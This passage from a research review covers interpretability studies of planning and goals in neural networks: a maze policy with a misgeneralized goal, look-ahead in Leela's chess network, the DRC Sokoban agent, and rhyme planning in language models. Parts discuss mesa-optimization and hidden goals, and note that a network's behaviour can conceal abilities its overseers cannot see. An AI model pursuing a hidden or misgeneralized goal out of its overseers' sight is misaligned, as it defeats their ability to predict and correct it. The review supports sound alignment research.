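*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that giving a planning agent a better model of its environment should reduce failures of capability, but can make things worse if the agent is planning toward the wrong goal. Strengthening the DRC's plans helped because they led toward solving the puzzle.

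### The search for goals in other agents

The closest anyone has come to editing a goal in a comparable agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

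They then found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the deciding square changed in 40% of mazes. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

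This control was only partial. The network sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. Mini and colleagues changed the network's record of where the cheese is. The tendency to approach cheese lies elsewhere in the network, as does the tendency to head for the corner, which is the misgeneralized goal. In the DRC, the counterparts to the cheese channels are the channels that mark targets. Editing those might change where the agent pushes its boxes, but it too would alter the recorded location of the targets without changing the agent's preference for reaching them.

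More recent work has made more progress on predicting goals than on locating them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to fetch objects of particular colors and shapes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and scored each object based on the agents' choices. In about 90% of pairs held back from the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Designers could use it to spot a wrong goal before deploying an agent, but it describes only behavior and doesn't identify anything in the network that they could edit.

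*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the internals of a language model that navigates a grid. Its probes recovered plans several steps long and a rough map that includes the positions of the agent and its destination. As with the cheese, knowing where the model represents its destination does not explain why it goes there. The paper states that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

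*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small linear networks each learned one of two tasks, and classifiers trained on the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. The paper's explanation is that networks can realize the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. This is a good reason to doubt that one detector could identify goals from the weights of any network, but it is weaker evidence against studying activations and testing them with interventions. For plans, at least, separate training runs of the DRC produced a common structure that researchers could recognize, the path channels.

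## Look-ahead in chess networks and the use of small planners as test cases

Researchers have also found a chess network that uses future moves to choose its present one. The network is much larger than the DRC agent, and its developers built it to win games, not to study planning. But it was trained differently, which affects what researchers can learn from it about learned optimizers. Later work found that the network often fails to play the winning move its look-ahead has identified.

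### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, it combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves and judges positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a given position. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, some 85 times as many as the DRC. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

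Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single winning move. They counted each side's turns separately, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply. To exclude puzzles that simple pattern recognition could solve, they dropped any that a weaker version of Leela got right. They also dropped any that Leela itself got wrong, leaving about 22,500 of the original 900,000 puzzles.

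The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle but replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's output very little. If Leela looks ahead, replacing the activations at the square where the third move will land should make it less likely to find the first move.

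In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds of the best move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability *p* from 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They then looked for how this information reaches the choice of the current move. Leela is a transformer and moves information between squares through 360 attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

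Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands, so the network could not use them to compute what the piece would do there. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

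This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but the researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which it would have to do to count as searching.

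*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead the network looks and whether it considers alternatives. The fifth move often affects the network's choice. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe predicted its landing square only slightly better from this network than from an untrained one. The head that passes information back from the third move seems to do the same for the fifth. Its importance depends on the position, and in some kinds of puzzle no single head matters much.

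To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz used 609 positions with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. This suggests that the later consequences of both lines affect the choice, though it doesn't show how the network weighs them. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

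### How chess and Sokoban compare

The table compares the evidence for the two networks. A transition model is a representation of how each action changes the situation.

| | Leela's policy network | DRC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Results of an external tree search | Reward alone |
| Future moves represented | Third move clearly, fifth and seventh less so | Routes for boxes and the agent, up to about 50 steps ahead |
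| Causal effect | Patching the third move's square lowers the best move's log odds by 1.88 | Editing box path channels changes the next move 86.3% of the time |
| Comparison of alternatives | Indirect evidence from positions with two good moves | Rival routes compete through identified weights |
| Transition model | Heads that follow each piece's moves | Kernels that extend paths, and signals that stop them at walls |
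| Objective located | No | No, though activation strength partly acts as a value |

The evidence for a learned transition model is also stronger for Sokoban. Leela's designers built part of the rules into its input, which includes, for each square, the other squares a piece could reach from there in one move. The DRC received only a small image of the board and had to learn what a push does.

The training signal matters most for the question of mesa-optimization. Leela's training games come from the full engine, which runs a tree search before each move. The search visits promising moves more often, and the policy network learns to predict the share of visits that each move receives. If the search visits move *m* a total of *N*(*m*) times, training minimizes

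−Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *q*(*m*) log *p*(*m*), where *q*(*m*) = *N*(*m*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *N*(*k*)

and *p*(*m*) is the probability that the network gives the move. The target *q* already reflects the many future positions that the search examined, so the network had a planner as its teacher. It is close to the case that Guez and colleagues imagined, a network that has learned to imitate a planner. The DRC had no such teacher.

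Leela is therefore weaker evidence that training on reward alone can produce a planner. In one respect, Leela still had to learn look-ahead on its own, because its training target includes only how often the search visited each first move, not the lines the search explored afterwards. Jenner and colleagues suggest using Leela or similar networks to study the risks of mesa-optimization in a toy setting. That seems reasonable for studying how look-ahead works, but the DRC is better suited to studying how a planner arises when nobody has supplied one.

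### When the network overrides its own solution

Leela also shows that a network can find a solution and then not use it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek used the logit lens to see which move the network ranked highest at each layer. This method removes what all the later layers would have added. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but lost to another move in the final output.

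They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Almost half end in checkmate.

When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from the 2024 study on these positions, they found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. These results suggest that look-ahead still works in these positions and that the middle layers don't find the right move just by luck. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's other output, which estimates the chance of winning, was also higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the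 network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using measures such as king safety from another chess engine, they found that the late layers favor safer moves than the early layers do. They then shifted the network's activations in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The same steering raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network now failed 129 that it had solved before. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in this set that no layer had solved, so some of the benefit comes from bolder play, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, nearly twice that rate. This supports the idea that a preference for safety was overriding solutions the network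 had already found, though the researchers haven't traced how the late layers override them.

To check whether the training signal favored safe moves in these positions, the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, so the training objective would have favored that move. The network had probably not been trained on these positions and applied a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games.

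This means that finding a planner inside a network does not establish that the planner controls the output. An overseer who read only Leela's look-ahead would often have predicted a sacrifice when the network played a quiet move. Judging a network only by its behavior is a more worrying mistake, because the network could contain a dangerous ability that its behavior doesn't show, and a change in circumstances could weaken whatever holds that ability back.

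The evidence that the plan controls behavior is better for the DRC, because editing the plan usually changes what the agent does with the boxes. But those tests don't show why the agent fails some levels. Researchers could check whether its path channels held a workable plan that it didn't follow.

### The case for and against small planners

The DRC agent could be useful for testing interpretability tools. Its weights are public, and it has about 1% as many parameters as GPT-2 small, which is itself very small for a language model by current standards. Researchers can also look at the board to see whether a decoded plan makes sense.

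The DRC's main advantage as a test case is that researchers already know part of how it works. When they use a new tool to explain a large model, they usually can't tell what the explanation has missed. On the DRC, they can compare the explanation with the path channels and the kernels that extend them. For example, the probes used in 2024 missed rival routes that researchers later found by reading the weights, so they could now test whether a new tool finds those routes.

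Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that their account is unusually detailed for a network this complex. Many explanations of language models cover simpler algorithms or apply to a single prompt, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input.

In their talk on the results, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest the network as a test case for automating interpretability. The automatic labeling they used on other training runs is a start. The program measures how well each channel's activity predicts future moves in each direction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and labels the channel if the score is above 0.95. It identified box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. It also found all four channels that spread the next move across the whole board and three of the four that mark it at the agent's own square. So far, the program only looks for kinds of channel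 that people had already found by hand, and finding a new kind would be a harder test.

The main objection to using the DRC as a test case is that it is unusually easy to interpret, because its channels have the same layout as the board. Most networks' internals are not laid out like their task. The results also come mainly from one game and one architecture.

The known answer also has gaps, including the 21 unlabeled channels and the agent's unexplained switching between boxes. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change its plan for no apparent benefit. If researchers use a new tool and find something unfamiliar in the DRC, it may be hard to tell whether the finding is real or an error.

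The DRC's most serious gap as a test case is that no one has located its objective. Alignment researchers especially want tools that find a network's goal, but the DRC can't be used to check those tools' answers until someone finds its objective or trains versions with goals that differ in known ways. It is a useful minimum test for tools that find plans. A tool that fails on such a small and orderly network probably won't work on a language model, but success on the DRC is much weaker evidence that it will.

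### Planning inside language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether they plan, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features, or interpretable patterns of activity, for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

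Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". When a feature for "rabbit" or "green" was injected into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the earlier words often changed to suit it. Similarly, editing a later step in the Sokoban corridor experiment changed an earlier one.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method also relies on a substitute model that imitates the original imperfectly, and they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because Claude's weights are not public, outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

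In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the model's activations at a single token. This changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in small models. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

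In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models from three families. But replacing the activations there redirected the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. The others, which had up to 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. Steering at that word worked consistently for Maar and colleagues, but it may change the word the model has to rhyme with rather than a plan it has already made.

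Maar and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then asked the models to complete those lines without seeing the first line. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line helped prepare for it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. The paper tests Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the later word made "an" less likely,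 so it met the standard, but it planned only one word ahead.

In couplets, the larger models prepared a rhyme, and steering could change it about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that larger models plan more but rarely plan far ahead. They disagree with Maar and colleagues partly because they require stronger evidence that the earlier words prepare for the later one.

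There is good evidence that some language models prepare for a particular word before they write it, but much weaker evidence that they compare several plans. "Rabbit" and "habit" are the closest parallel to the alternative routes in Sokoban, but the study doesn't show a mechanism like the DRC's for choosing between the two words. All these models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models may plan further ahead.

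The type of training may matter as well as size. During ordinary training, a language model always sees the correct preceding words, even where it would have chosen wrong ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The DRC agent fits this suggestion, since it learned entirely from the consequences of its own moves.

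Several methods from the Sokoban work carry over to language models. Researchers can use probes to find a candidate plan and interventions to test whether the model uses it. Ma and Rui's results and the agent-direction probe in Sokoban both show why researchers need the two together. Researchers can also edit a later step in the plan and check whether earlier steps change. The layer-by-layer method used on Leela came from work on language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite cases where a language model's late layers override a correct answer, for instance when the prompt contains false examples.

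Reading a plan directly from the channels does not work for language models, because they have no board and their neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Researchers often have to train additional networks to separate this mixed activity into features, which takes a lot of computing power. Finding goals is harder still. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word that researchers could trace back to it. They propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, but say there has been little work on this.
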